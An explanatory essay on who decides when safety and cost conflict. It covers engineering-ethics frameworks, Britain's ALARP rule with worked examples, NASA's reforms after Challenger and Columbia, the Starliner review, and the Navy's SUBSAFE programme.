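# How far the authority of safety staff extends over cost and deployment decisions

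## Technical questions, business questions and the decisions that are both

Organisations that build or run dangerous things, such as spacecraft, submarines, reactors, oil wells, aircraft, medicines and now advanced AI models, employ people to assess and reduce the danger. These *safety staff* are mostly engineers, though in a bank they are risk analysts. They work alongside *executives*, the managers (including the chief executive) who are responsible for budget, schedule and business results. By custom, safety staff judge the technical questions, while executives control the money and usually make the *release decision*, which is whether and when to launch, start up, sell or deploy.

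The custom is easy to follow when a question is purely technical or purely about business. Engineers decide how fast a crack is growing in a pipe, and managers decide which supplier offers better credit. But replacing the pipe both costs money and makes the workers safer, so the custom doesn't settle who decides whether to replace it this year. Safeguards also can't remove all the danger, and somebody has to decide formally that the remaining danger, or *residual risk*, is worth taking. Safety specialists call this decision *risk acceptance*, and much of the argument over the authority of safety staff is about who should make it.

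### Advising and deciding

Businesses have long answered this by distinguishing between staff and line. American railroads adopted the distinction from the US Army in the nineteenth century, as the philosopher Michael Davis explains in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1998). Line managers command their subordinates and answer to their superiors. Staff specialists have almost no subordinates and give managers information, advice and technical help. In the pure form of the scheme, engineers provide facts, managers make decisions, and an engineer who dislikes a decision can only say so.

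Safety staff can hold a good deal more power than that. In rising order, the possibilities are:

- *Advice*: the right to a hearing. Executives must listen, and may then do as they like.
- *Concurrence*: work cannot go on until the safety staff agree. If they refuse, the dispute normally climbs to someone more senior, who can settle it either way.
- *Veto*: the safety staff can stop a proposal alone, and no executive can reverse them.
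- *The right to stop work*: the holder can halt an operation that is already running, on the spot and without waiting for a review meeting, while the cost of the halt mounts by the hour.
- *Legal power over release*: the law requires a particular person's approval before a product leaves the building. A chief executive who overrides that person breaks the law and not just company policy.
- *Control of a budget*: the safety staff have money of their own for tests, people and equipment.

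Budget control comes last because the other powers only let people object or refuse. Someone who can veto a bad valve still needs control of the budget to buy a good one. The order is only rough, because an organisation can give someone a strong power without the weaker ones. For example, a technician may have the right to stop a machine but no say in its design.

Safety staff can also have less power in practice than on paper. *Engineering Ethics* (Harris, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019), a standard textbook, reports a complaint that in-house ethics officers cannot judge their organisation objectively because they depend on it for their salaries and grew up in its culture. The same complaint applies to safety staff. The textbook also suggests that, apart from dismissal, dissenting employees probably most fear discrimination in promotion and job assignments long after the dispute is over.

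### Engineering decisions and management decisions

Harris and colleagues also made the best-known attempt to say who should make which decisions. They call a decision a *proper engineering decision* if engineers should make it, or if professional engineering standards should at least govern it. A decision qualifies if it involves technical matters that need engineering expertise, or if it falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially the duty to protect public health and safety.

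A *proper management decision* is one that managers should make, or at least one that management considerations should govern. It must involve the well-being of the organisation (cost, scheduling, marketing, employee morale or welfare), and it must not force engineers or other professionals into "unacceptable compromises with their own technical or ethical standards".

The definitions are deliberately lopsided, so cost can never turn an engineering decision into a management one if the cheaper option breaks engineering standards. On this account, the lopsidedness reflects how the two groups reason. Managers weigh all considerations against one another, while engineers consider price and delivery date only after a design meets minimum standards of safety and quality. But according to the textbook, if engineers want much more than acceptable safety, it is no longer clear that their judgement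 should prevail.

In their example, an engineer named Johnson must choose between two valves for a chemical plant. In one version, valve B fails the minimum specification and has already caused fatal disasters, while valve A is excellent and costs 5 percent more, which the firm can easily afford. That is plainly an engineering decision, even though a friend of Johnson's manager sells valve B. In another version, managers should decide, because the valves are equally good and safe and the choice depends on a 15 percent price difference, delivery times and which manufacturer might become a customer.

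In the version of the case that matters here, Valve A is somewhat safer because it has a slightly better record of long-term reliability, but Valve B is 10 percent cheaper and arrives sooner. Harris and colleagues say that reasonable people might differ over who should decide, and they offer no formula. Counting the considerations on each side would not settle the matter, since one may outweigh all the others combined. Harris and colleagues leave the question equally open for a manufacturing process so expensive that it might put the company out of business, where the cheaper alternative pollutes more and nobody knows whether the pollution harms anyone.

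### The case for leaving value choices to executives

Van de Poel and Royakkers (2011), in *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering*, describe a simpler position called *separatism*, in which engineers supply the technical facts and managers and politicians make the value choices. Aerostudents' *Ethics Summary*, a set of student course notes, describes a similar "tripartite model", in which engineers answer to employers, customers and colleagues for their technical choices, while managers are responsible to society. Separatism goes further than the valve example. Harris and colleagues treat a threat to public safety as a reason to give engineers the decision, whereas a separatist wants engineers to report how big the threat is and leave the decision to managers and politicians.

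This view has a lot in its favor. Knowing how often a valve fails does not make an engineer an authority on how much society should spend to prevent a death. The engineer also tends to focus on one hazard, while the executive has to consider forty, and money spent on one cannot be spent on another. If the same money would save more lives when spent on a different hazard, the engineer who wins the argument has made the company more dangerous. Safety also competes with other goods, some just as serious. If a company holds back a medicine for another year of tests, patients go untreated for that year.

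Executives are accountable for late deliveries and lost contracts as well as accidents. Someone who can refuse but never has to answer for the consequences has little reason to say yes. As Davis points out, the public record is probably unfair to executives. A manager who overrules an engineer and turns out to be right doesn't make the news. An engineer's excessive caution can ruin a company without causing the kind of scandal that leads to hearings and books.

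One reply is that executives don't understand the technology well enough to choose. Harris and colleagues say that most managers are not engineers, and that engineers complain of having to oversimplify. Davis, by contrast, found that almost all the managers of engineers he and his co-workers met were former engineers, and the group had to search for a company where some were not. At that company, an engineer described explaining things to his manager in "baby talk" and then watching him pass the recommendation on wrongly. So the strength of the objection varies by firm, and a firm can meet it by promoting people who understand the technology.

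### Who sorts the decisions

The main objection to both separatism and the textbook definitions is that someone has to classify a decision before it can go to the right group, and promotion policy doesn't help with that. Executives could call almost anything a business matter, because almost every safety measure costs money, while safety staff could claim most of the budget, because most spending affects safety in some way. Harris and colleagues deliberately leave "technical matters", "safety" and "unacceptable" undefined, arguing that clear cases don't need definitions and that definitions wouldn't settle disputed ones. That is probably right, but it gives the power in disputed cases to whoever classifies them, as when a superior told an engineering vice-president to think like a manager before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986.

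Davis describes a case in which a maker of pleasure-boat engines asked a supplier for a cheap part that would outlast the engine in normal use but wear out fast at full power. The supplier's engineer recommended against making it. After much discussion, his superior went ahead, reasoning that a failed motor raised no safety issue and that there was no real quality issue either, since pleasure boats never run at full power for long. The customer accepted legal responsibility in writing. A few years later, a new owner of the engine business put the engines into towboats, and the parts failed after a few hundred hours of towing. Nothing in Davis's account suggests that anyone was hurt. But by ruling that the decision raised neither a safety question nor a quality question, the superior had made it a purely commercial one.

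Davis and his co-workers studied ordinary technical decisions by interviewing 60 engineers and managers at ten companies, nine of them manufacturers and one a construction firm, in open-ended conversations of about ninety minutes. They expected to find the staff-line scheme, in which engineers lay out options and defer to managers, who choose. Some people began by describing their work that way ("it's their money", said one engineer) but went on to describe something else. Managers rarely overruled an engineer outright. When cost or schedule seemed to outweigh an engineering recommendation, the manager explained the extra reasons and tried to win the engineer's agreement or find a compromise. If they still disagreed, both sides took it to mean that they lacked information, and they ran another test or put the decision off.

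In the companies that put customer satisfaction first, many engineers said they should have the "last word" on safety, and they claimed it on nothing else. Managers agreed, saying they might overrule an engineer on a business issue but not on safety or exposure to dangerous materials.

This is decent evidence that the textbook division matches what people in such firms believe, but weaker evidence of what happens under pressure. The researchers approached only companies where one of them had a contact, the companies chose the interviewees, and Davis suspects a bias towards "good companies". None of the ten firms put financial targets first. He heard about firms that did so only from people who had worked in them, and he hypothesises that engineers there get less of the crucial information and have less influence. Reaching consensus also takes time, and people who can always run another test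 seldom find out who has the final say.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law has a rule for the mixed cases. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule lies at the heart of the country's health and safety system, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces together with local authorities. (HSE is a regulator, despite its name, and not a body of executives in the sense used above.)

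The meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's guide *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner of the workplace must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may leave the measure out only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure even when the costs exceed the benefits, unless they do so grossly. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to spare five employees bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

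Most cases are settled without weighing cost against risk. Where an industry has recognised good practice, HSE expects companies to follow it or to show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well. A cost-benefit analysis cannot excuse a breach of a statutory duty, an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering, and it is never sufficient on its own. The engineers rank considerations in a similar way, requiring a minimum standard to be met before any balancing begins.

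Above the floor, the outcome depends on how much disproportion is "gross". HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider, and that it has no formula of its own. It does have rules of thumb. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These allow costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones.

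An example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose an accident at a plant would kill 10 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. A measure costing £2 million would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000 for 20 years. The yearly chance falls by 0.0009, so the measure averts 10 × 0.0009 × 20 = 0.18 expected deaths. At a round £2 million per life, that benefit is worth £360,000, so the measure costs about 5.6 times its benefit.

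If the company must spend up to three times the benefit, its limit is £1.08 million and it does not have to adopt the measure. If it must spend up to ten times the benefit, the limit is £3.6 million and it does. The plant and the engineer's probabilities are the same in both cases, so whoever chooses the factor decides whether the measure is required. On the Sizewell figures, the result could depend on whether the ten people are employees or neighbours at high risk.

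Or nearly so, because the probabilities are soft too. Major accidents are rare, and in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* the regulator warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Here is the same £2 million measure with the engineer's estimate three times lower and three times higher:

| Yearly chance, before and after | Expected deaths averted | Value | Limit at threefold | Limit at tenfold |
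|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 → 1 in 30,000 | 0.06 | £120,000 | £360,000: fails | £1.2 million: fails |
| 1 in 1,000 → 1 in 10,000 | 0.18 | £360,000 | £1.08 million: fails | £3.6 million: passes |
| 3 in 1,000 → 3 in 10,000 | 0.54 | £1.08 million | £3.24 million: passes | £10.8 million: passes |

An engineer can therefore make the measure pass at either factor by choosing the cautious end of an honest range, or make it fail by choosing the other end. This is awkward for separatism, since the "facts" the engineer hands over already contain a judgement about which way to err. HSE leans towards caution. If a cost exceeds the permitted multiple by less than the uncertainty in the inputs, HSE does not regard the result as a compelling reason to refuse the measure, unless the analyst has already used the extreme value. In the middle row the cost is less than twice the threefold limit, so even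 there a refusal would be hard to defend.

The arithmetic can also produce small sums. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 25-year life, where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year. Using 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, removing the risk entirely is worth £9,283. Even if that figure is multiplied by ten, the company might reasonably have to spend only about £93,000. An executive may well choose to spend more. HSE notes that reputation, share price and customers often strongly influence such decisions, although the law does not require a company to count them.

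In that example, a company that wants to use a factor below ten has to justify it, so outsiders can challenge the choice. The burden falls on what HSE calls the "duty-holder", here the company as a whole. The company decides whether a safety engineer or a finance director picks the number.

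## NASA: from overruled engineers to a technical authority

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. By about 11 p.m. their managers had reversed the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. NASA has rearranged the powers of its engineers and safety staff several times since then, which makes it possible to compare different arrangements within one organisation.

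### The teleconference

The engineers worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that seal each booster's joints against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one behind it. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers afterwards found jet-black grease between them, a sign that hot gas had blown past the primary ring. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with cold, stiff rubber to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. He feared the rubber would seal so slowly that the secondary ring might not work as a backup.

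At about 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers in Utah put their case by telephone to NASA managers at the launch site in Florida and at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Most of what follows comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. The data behind that number were weak, because gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly said the damage on the cold flight was much worse, but he could not quantify the effect of temperature. He had been trying since October to get data on the rings' resilience.

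George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering at NASA's Marshall center, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, saw nothing in the data to change the reasoning behind earlier flights. He objected to setting a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. By his own account, he may have asked whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first supported the engineers, then asked for five minutes off the line.

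The break lasted about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told his colleagues that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, used a sketch and photographs to argue their case until they saw that nobody was listening. According to a first-person account on the Online Ethics Center website, Mason then asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position.

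The four managers who made the decision had technical reasons. Tests had shown that a ring could still seal with about three times as much material missing as on the worst earlier flight, and they expected the secondary ring to hold if the primary one failed. But according to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, and nobody asked him to contribute to the new recommendation. When Kilminster read it out, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody did.

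Hardy would not overrule the contractor, which gave Thiokol something close to a right of concurrence. But that right belonged to the company, and its engineers could only advise. Boisjoly accepted this arrangement, telling the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

He and Lund both described the burden of proof as abnormal. Thiokol usually had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That night its engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail, which they couldn't do because damaged seals had held before. The data were so poor that whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

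The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him.

### Safety staff whom nobody invited

Boisjoly and Thompson were booster engineers. NASA had its own safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission was surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned them. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At the launch site, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors who were preparing shuttles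 for flight.

These offices missed an increase in O-ring trouble that is easy to see in hindsight. Inspectors found one case in the main booster joints in the first nine shuttle flights, but more than half the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had at least one.

The project manager could also waive launch constraints, which are formal holds for flight safety problems. After severe erosion of a seal in 1985, Marshall imposed a constraint on the next six flights, and Mulloy waived it each time. The Commission found that the project had not told the managers above it about the constraint, although NASA's rules required it to.

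Those managers didn't hear about the teleconference either. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, and Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said they would not have launched if they had known. Marshall had also ordered new booster casings to test the joints, but it handled the budget for this work directly with headquarters. Aldrich said that if he had been responsible for that budget, he would have seen that something was going on.

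### Vaughan's rival account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the Challenger disaster came from a mistake and not from misconduct. She had gone looking for a case in which managers knew the danger, broke the rules and launched anyway to keep to the schedule, as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but NASA's records changed her mind.

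She attributes this to a process she calls the *normalisation of deviance*. When a booster came back damaged, engineers and managers together analysed the damage, found what looked like a local cause, fixed it and certified the risk as acceptable. Each decision was reasonable given the previous ones, but together they widened the range of damage that everyone considered normal.

She reads the teleconference the same way. Thiokol's engineers rushed their charts to meet a deadline they had set themselves, and NASA's managers found errors that undercut the argument. During the break, people at the other sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch, and because the line was on mute, they never learned that its engineers still objected. All but one of those engineers left expecting more damage to the boosters, but no catastrophe. In this account, cost and schedule matter a great deal because they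 shape what everyone, including engineers, finds reasonable, even if nobody knowingly trades lives for money.

Vaughan and the Commission also disagree about the facts. She says the managers' supposed violations conformed to NASA's rules. Mulloy's testimony about the night itself supports her. He said he had not told Aldrich because the problem belonged at his own level and broke no launch criterion. His testimony doesn't answer the Commission's complaint about the unreported launch constraint. A House committee report put more weight on pressure, some of it from Congress, which had shifted NASA's priorities towards productivity "at the cost of safety". Vaughan would probably accept much of that, since she too traces the pressure to political bargains over the shuttle's funding.

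If she is right, a veto for Thiokol's engineers could have saved Challenger, but it would probably not have stopped the earlier flights, which the engineers had helped to certify. After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against damage for every launch, which nobody at Thiokol or NASA had done, and found a clear correlation.

Vaughan suggests that strict numerical proof is appropriate for a decision to fly, but that the intuition of the people closest to the hardware should be enough to hold a launch in conditions no one has met before. This would sometimes delay launches that would have gone well, which was Mulloy's concern when he asked about April.

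### Columbia and the price of safety services

After Challenger, NASA created a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator who reported directly to NASA's head. Seventeen years later, after the next shuttle disaster, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that this had not fixed the problem. It found that the associate administrator had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in NASA, and that those staff still depended on other programmes and centres for funding.

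NASA launched Columbia on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam fell off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, the shuttle broke up, and its crew of seven died.

In the sixteen days between, engineers tried to find out how bad the damage was. Bob Page, who chaired the group that analysed launch photographs, asked a senior shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, about using classified military equipment to photograph the wing in orbit. Hale pursued the request on the fifth day of the flight, according to a NASA case study (2011). Other engineers also wanted images, but none were taken. The Board found overwhelming evidence that the programme's leaders had decided the strike was only a maintenance problem long before anyone analysed it, so they saw no need for pictures.

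Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, remembered it differently. Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) reports that she said she never received a formal request. According to The New York Times (2003), she said she had heard that somebody wanted images and had spent much of 22 January trying unsuccessfully to find out who. Among other places, she asked in the room where Rodney Rocha, a chief engineer for the shuttle's structure, was working. He later regretted not speaking up at her team's meeting.

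So Ham may well be telling the truth, but the engineers may still have had no workable way to get images. The Board criticized leaders for spending at least as much time checking whether people had followed the hierarchy's rules as asking why anyone would want images. Nobody knows whether images would have saved the crew.

The schedule was also tight. NASA wanted to launch a key section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than sixteen months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board sided with the workforce.

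A similar piece of foam had come off in October 2002. Managers classed that loss as an "action" instead of the more serious "in-flight anomaly", the first time they had done so for foam from that part of the tank. They then let the deadline for explaining it slip until after Columbia's launch.

Safety staff had little means of halting an operation, although NASA had told the Board that any employee could do so at the first sign of a problem. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from each space centre, so the programme's budget determined how much checking it received, and safety staff depended for their livelihoods on the people they checked. The programme manager had only one person on safety staff. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, a single official represented the centre, the programme and headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of their own work before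 launches.

The Board said this left safety staff either to approve the programme's decisions without scrutiny or to argue in committee against people with more information and more analysts. Government auditors had warned about the funding in 1990, but NASA had not changed it.

### Recommendations R7.5-1 and R7.5-2

The Board wanted to take the technical rules away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. Its model was partly the US Navy's submarine and reactor programmes. In recommendation R7.5-1, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent "Technical Engineering Authority" that would be responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them. At a minimum, this authority was to:

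- develop and maintain the technical standards for the whole shuttle programme;
- be the only body that could grant waivers to them;
- analyse trends and risks at every level, from subsystems up to the whole enterprise;
- own the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards;
- analyse hazards that cut across different parts of the shuttle;
- decide what counts as an anomalous event;
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch;
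- approve the plan for recertifying the shuttles if NASA flew them beyond 2010.

NASA headquarters was to fund the technical authority directly, and the authority was to have no connection to, or responsibility for, schedule or programme cost. Its engineers would control the requirements. Under Recommendation R7.5-2, the headquarters Office of Safety and Mission Assurance was to have independent resources and direct line authority over the entire shuttle safety organisation, so that safety staff would form a separate chain reporting to headquarters and not to the programme.

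Several items on the list address specific failures. Under these rules, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and shuttle managers could not have downgraded the foam loss of October 2002. The Board also thought an independent safety function should be able to stop launch preparations, or intervene after launch if something went wrong. In 2002, a task force had proposed that such a function hold one of three "keys" to every launch. The Board did not consider this a perfect solution, but it agreed that the function needed to be independent.

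The Board cited the record of the US Air Force, which had the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, independently verify that its rockets were ready. Its launches failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

The recommendations also left the money for better parts with the executives. In 2000 NASA had presented Congress with a programme of shuttle safety upgrades, but it later cancelled or postponed nearly all of them, mostly because of cost. The new authority would have had its own money for salaries and analysis. Separating it from programme costs protected its judgement but also kept it out of decisions about what to buy.

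### The Independent Technical Authority and its redirection

NASA's first response, in place by 2005, was the Independent Technical Authority. NASA's administrator delegated authority over technical requirements to the chief engineer, who passed it on to named experts called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. Warrant holders could approve or refuse departures from the requirements. They did not report to programme managers, and their funding came from a headquarters pool.

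A warrant holder had the same authority as a programme manager on questions of human safety, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters. The programme manager still decided everything else. This was close to what the Board had asked for, though the technical authority was a network of individuals rather than an organisation with its own staff.

The warrant system lasted about a year. In 2006 Michael Griffin, who had become administrator the year before, abolished the warrants and gave technical authority to the existing engineering organisations at NASA's centres, along with a chief engineer for each project. NASA reasoned that the experts who did the technical work should hold the authority, and that a permanent organisation should own a requirement rather than one named person. It also wanted to make clear who was responsible. Griffin complained that some people on the engineering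 side believed they owned all the requirements, including what a mission was supposed to achieve.

In Griffin's account, the programme manager is responsible for managing risk within limits on money, schedule and safety that other people set. Before a flight, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe operation, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety staff certify that the manager is right. Their three chains of command meet only in the administrator's office.

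After Griffin's change, engineers who work on a project full-time may find it harder to refuse that project's requests than an outside warrant holder would, which was part of the trouble at Marshall in 1986. But the people who know a spacecraft best are usually the ones who work on it. A distant authority can miss problems, or can depend on the project for its information, as the reviewers above Mulloy did. Griffin kept the engineers' chain of command separate from the programme manager's, which preserved some, but not all, of the distance from projects that the Board had recommended.

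NASA kept the basic structure in the 2021 revision of NPR 7120.5, its procedural requirements for spaceflight programmes. The structure has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. The programme manager formally accepts residual risk, but the relevant technical authorities must concur. Risks to human life also require the consent of the people who will bear them, such as astronauts, or of their representatives.

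Anyone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a *formal dissent*. If they dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management, and if necessary to the administrator. Managers should normally wait for the answer, but they may go ahead "at risk" if they judge that to be in the programme's interest and inform the level above.

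This is concurrence, as defined earlier, not a veto. It fixes two of the failures of 1986. Engineers can now take a dissent like Boisjoly's past the managers who rejected it, and safety staff must be involved.

### Starliner

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Several thrusters failed as it approached the space station. Boeing maintained over the summer that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA disagreed and sent it back empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

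The process worked on that decision, in the sense that the people who doubted the capsule prevailed over the company that had built it. Starliner landed safely without its crew, but one safe landing is poor evidence that the risk was acceptable or that NASA was too cautious. Shuttle managers had made the same inference about risk from flights that came back with eroded seals or missing foam.

The earlier decisions about Starliner look worse. NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025, which finished its report that November, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, published the report on 19 February 2026. The investigators blamed hardware failures and gaps in qualification, the testing meant to show that parts are fit to fly. They also blamed "leadership missteps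 and cultural breakdowns", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*.

In a NASA statement, Isaacman said the agency shared the blame with Boeing because it had accepted the capsule and launched two people in it. NASA's own rules required the engineering and safety authorities to concur first, so neither they nor the programme's managers caught the gaps. NASA promised corrective actions and changes in leadership.

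Isaacman also reclassified the flight as a "Type A mishap", NASA's most serious category, which includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. He said NASA should have done so from the start and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule, as ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports.

The Board had tried to prevent this kind of failure in 2003, when it wanted an authority with no stake in the schedule to decide what counted as an anomaly. How an event is classified affects who investigates it and how far up the hierarchy it is reported. Aldrich had testified in 1986 that he never learned of O-ring erosion through the anomaly reports because the booster project had not classed it as an anomaly. A formal dissent can bring an argument to the administrator, but only if someone inside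 NASA first recognises a problem and is willing to put their name to the dissent.

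## US Navy submarines: three separate powers

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who was responsible for submarine safety requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

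Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 percent substandard. If the other joints were similar, more than 400 were substandard in total. The yard ran the tests on a "not-to-delay" basis, which meant they could not hold up the ship, and Thresher went to sea.

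Within two months the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep seawater out of the submarine and to make sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

### Who can approve a bad fitting

The Naval Sea Systems Command, which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships, divides authority over SUBSAFE work among three offices. Sullivan described them as they stood in 2003:

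- The *programme manager* is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and must also make sure that the submarine meets the safety requirements.
- The *technical authority* sets those requirements and approves any waiver. It works through named experts, each with formal authority over one technical area.
- The *safety and quality assurance office* runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work.

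The engineer Nancy Leveson explains in *Engineering a Safer World* that this arrangement keeps managers from trading safety for cost or time, because they can choose only from options that the technical authority has approved.

Suppose an inspector finds a bad hull fitting near the end of a 20-month overhaul. The fitting carries seawater through the hull, and its wall is thinner than the specification allows. The submarine is due at sea in four weeks. The programme manager's staff suggest four options, and the technical authority rules on each. (The case is invented, but the powers are the Navy's.)

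| Option | Time needed | Can the manager choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fitting as it is | None | No |
| Leave it for a year, but limit how deep the submarine dives | None | Yes, with a waiver |
| Build up the wall by welding, then test it | 3 weeks | Yes |
| Replace the fitting | 10 weeks | Yes |

The manager can choose any of the last three for reasons of cost, schedule or military need, but can't choose the first, however small they think the risk is. The technical authority can't insist on a new fitting just because it would be the safest choice. A manager who dislikes all three can propose something else or bring better data.

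Harris and colleagues left open the choice between a somewhat safer valve and a cheaper one. Under the Navy's arrangement, if both valves meet the requirements, the manager chooses between them.

Much then depends on where the technical authority sets the minimum. When its experts approve a waiver, they must also ensure that the risk is acceptable. At NASA, by contrast, the programme manager formally accepts the risk and the technical authorities concur. Cost can still influence the Navy's minimum. The *NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange* (NASA, 2002), an interim report on how the Navy runs its submarine programmes, describes how the Navy and its contractors searched the safety requirements for savings that would preserve the requirements' intent while designing the Virginia class of submarines.

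After a major overhaul, the programme manager presents the evidence for certification to a senior admiral, with the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. This power is stronger than the concurrence NASA uses now, because a NASA manager can sometimes go ahead "at risk" while a dispute moves up the hierarchy.

The three offices are less separate than they appear, however. In 2002 the safety office and the managers of submarines already in service reported to the same admiral, who was also in charge of buying new ones. Leveson says the structure works only because top management supports it. Top management backs the requirements when managers complain that the requirements will prevent them from delivering a submarine.

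### Certification and audits

The Navy certifies a submarine using *objective quality evidence*, meaning statements of fact verifiable through observations, measurements or tests. Examples include weld records, pressure test results and the signatures of the people who did the work. If a welder repairs a hull fitting perfectly but nobody can produce the record, the Navy has no basis for certifying the repair.

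This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail. Under SUBSAFE, missing data about a critical part is enough to hold the ship. By contrast, when Thiokol's engineers opposed Challenger's launch, they felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

SUBSAFE also avoids most of the argument over probabilities that makes the British cost-benefit test so flexible. NASA's team found no significant use of probabilistic risk assessment, and Leveson says the programme excludes it because people usually can't verify the results. Engineers still have to use judgement to decide how thick a wall must be, but they do so before a particular ship is behind schedule.

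The safety office does two kinds of audit. A *certification audit* examines one submarine by checking a sample of its records and installed equipment. After a major overhaul, it also follows at least three critical components in depth. A *functional audit* examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's own headquarters, to see whether its procedures can produce work that can be certified. Leveson says that a typical team has 20 to 30 people, about 80 percent of them from other SUBSAFE sites, so the auditors know the work and take what they learn back to their own sites.

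The Navy added audits of organisations after finding problems in the 1980s. It had ordered a review of SUBSAFE in 1984 and made the safety office independent in 1985. Audits then found discrepancies, and several components failed. A group of senior experts found complacency "fostered by past success" and said people were starting to treat standards as goals. The Navy could not have learned of this complacency from its loss record, because no certified submarine had sunk.

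### Sixteen losses, then one

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 by Sullivan's count, or 15 by Leveson's, about one every three years. In the following forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE certified and sank in May 1968 with 99 people on board. Rear Admiral Clarke Orzalli, who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years.

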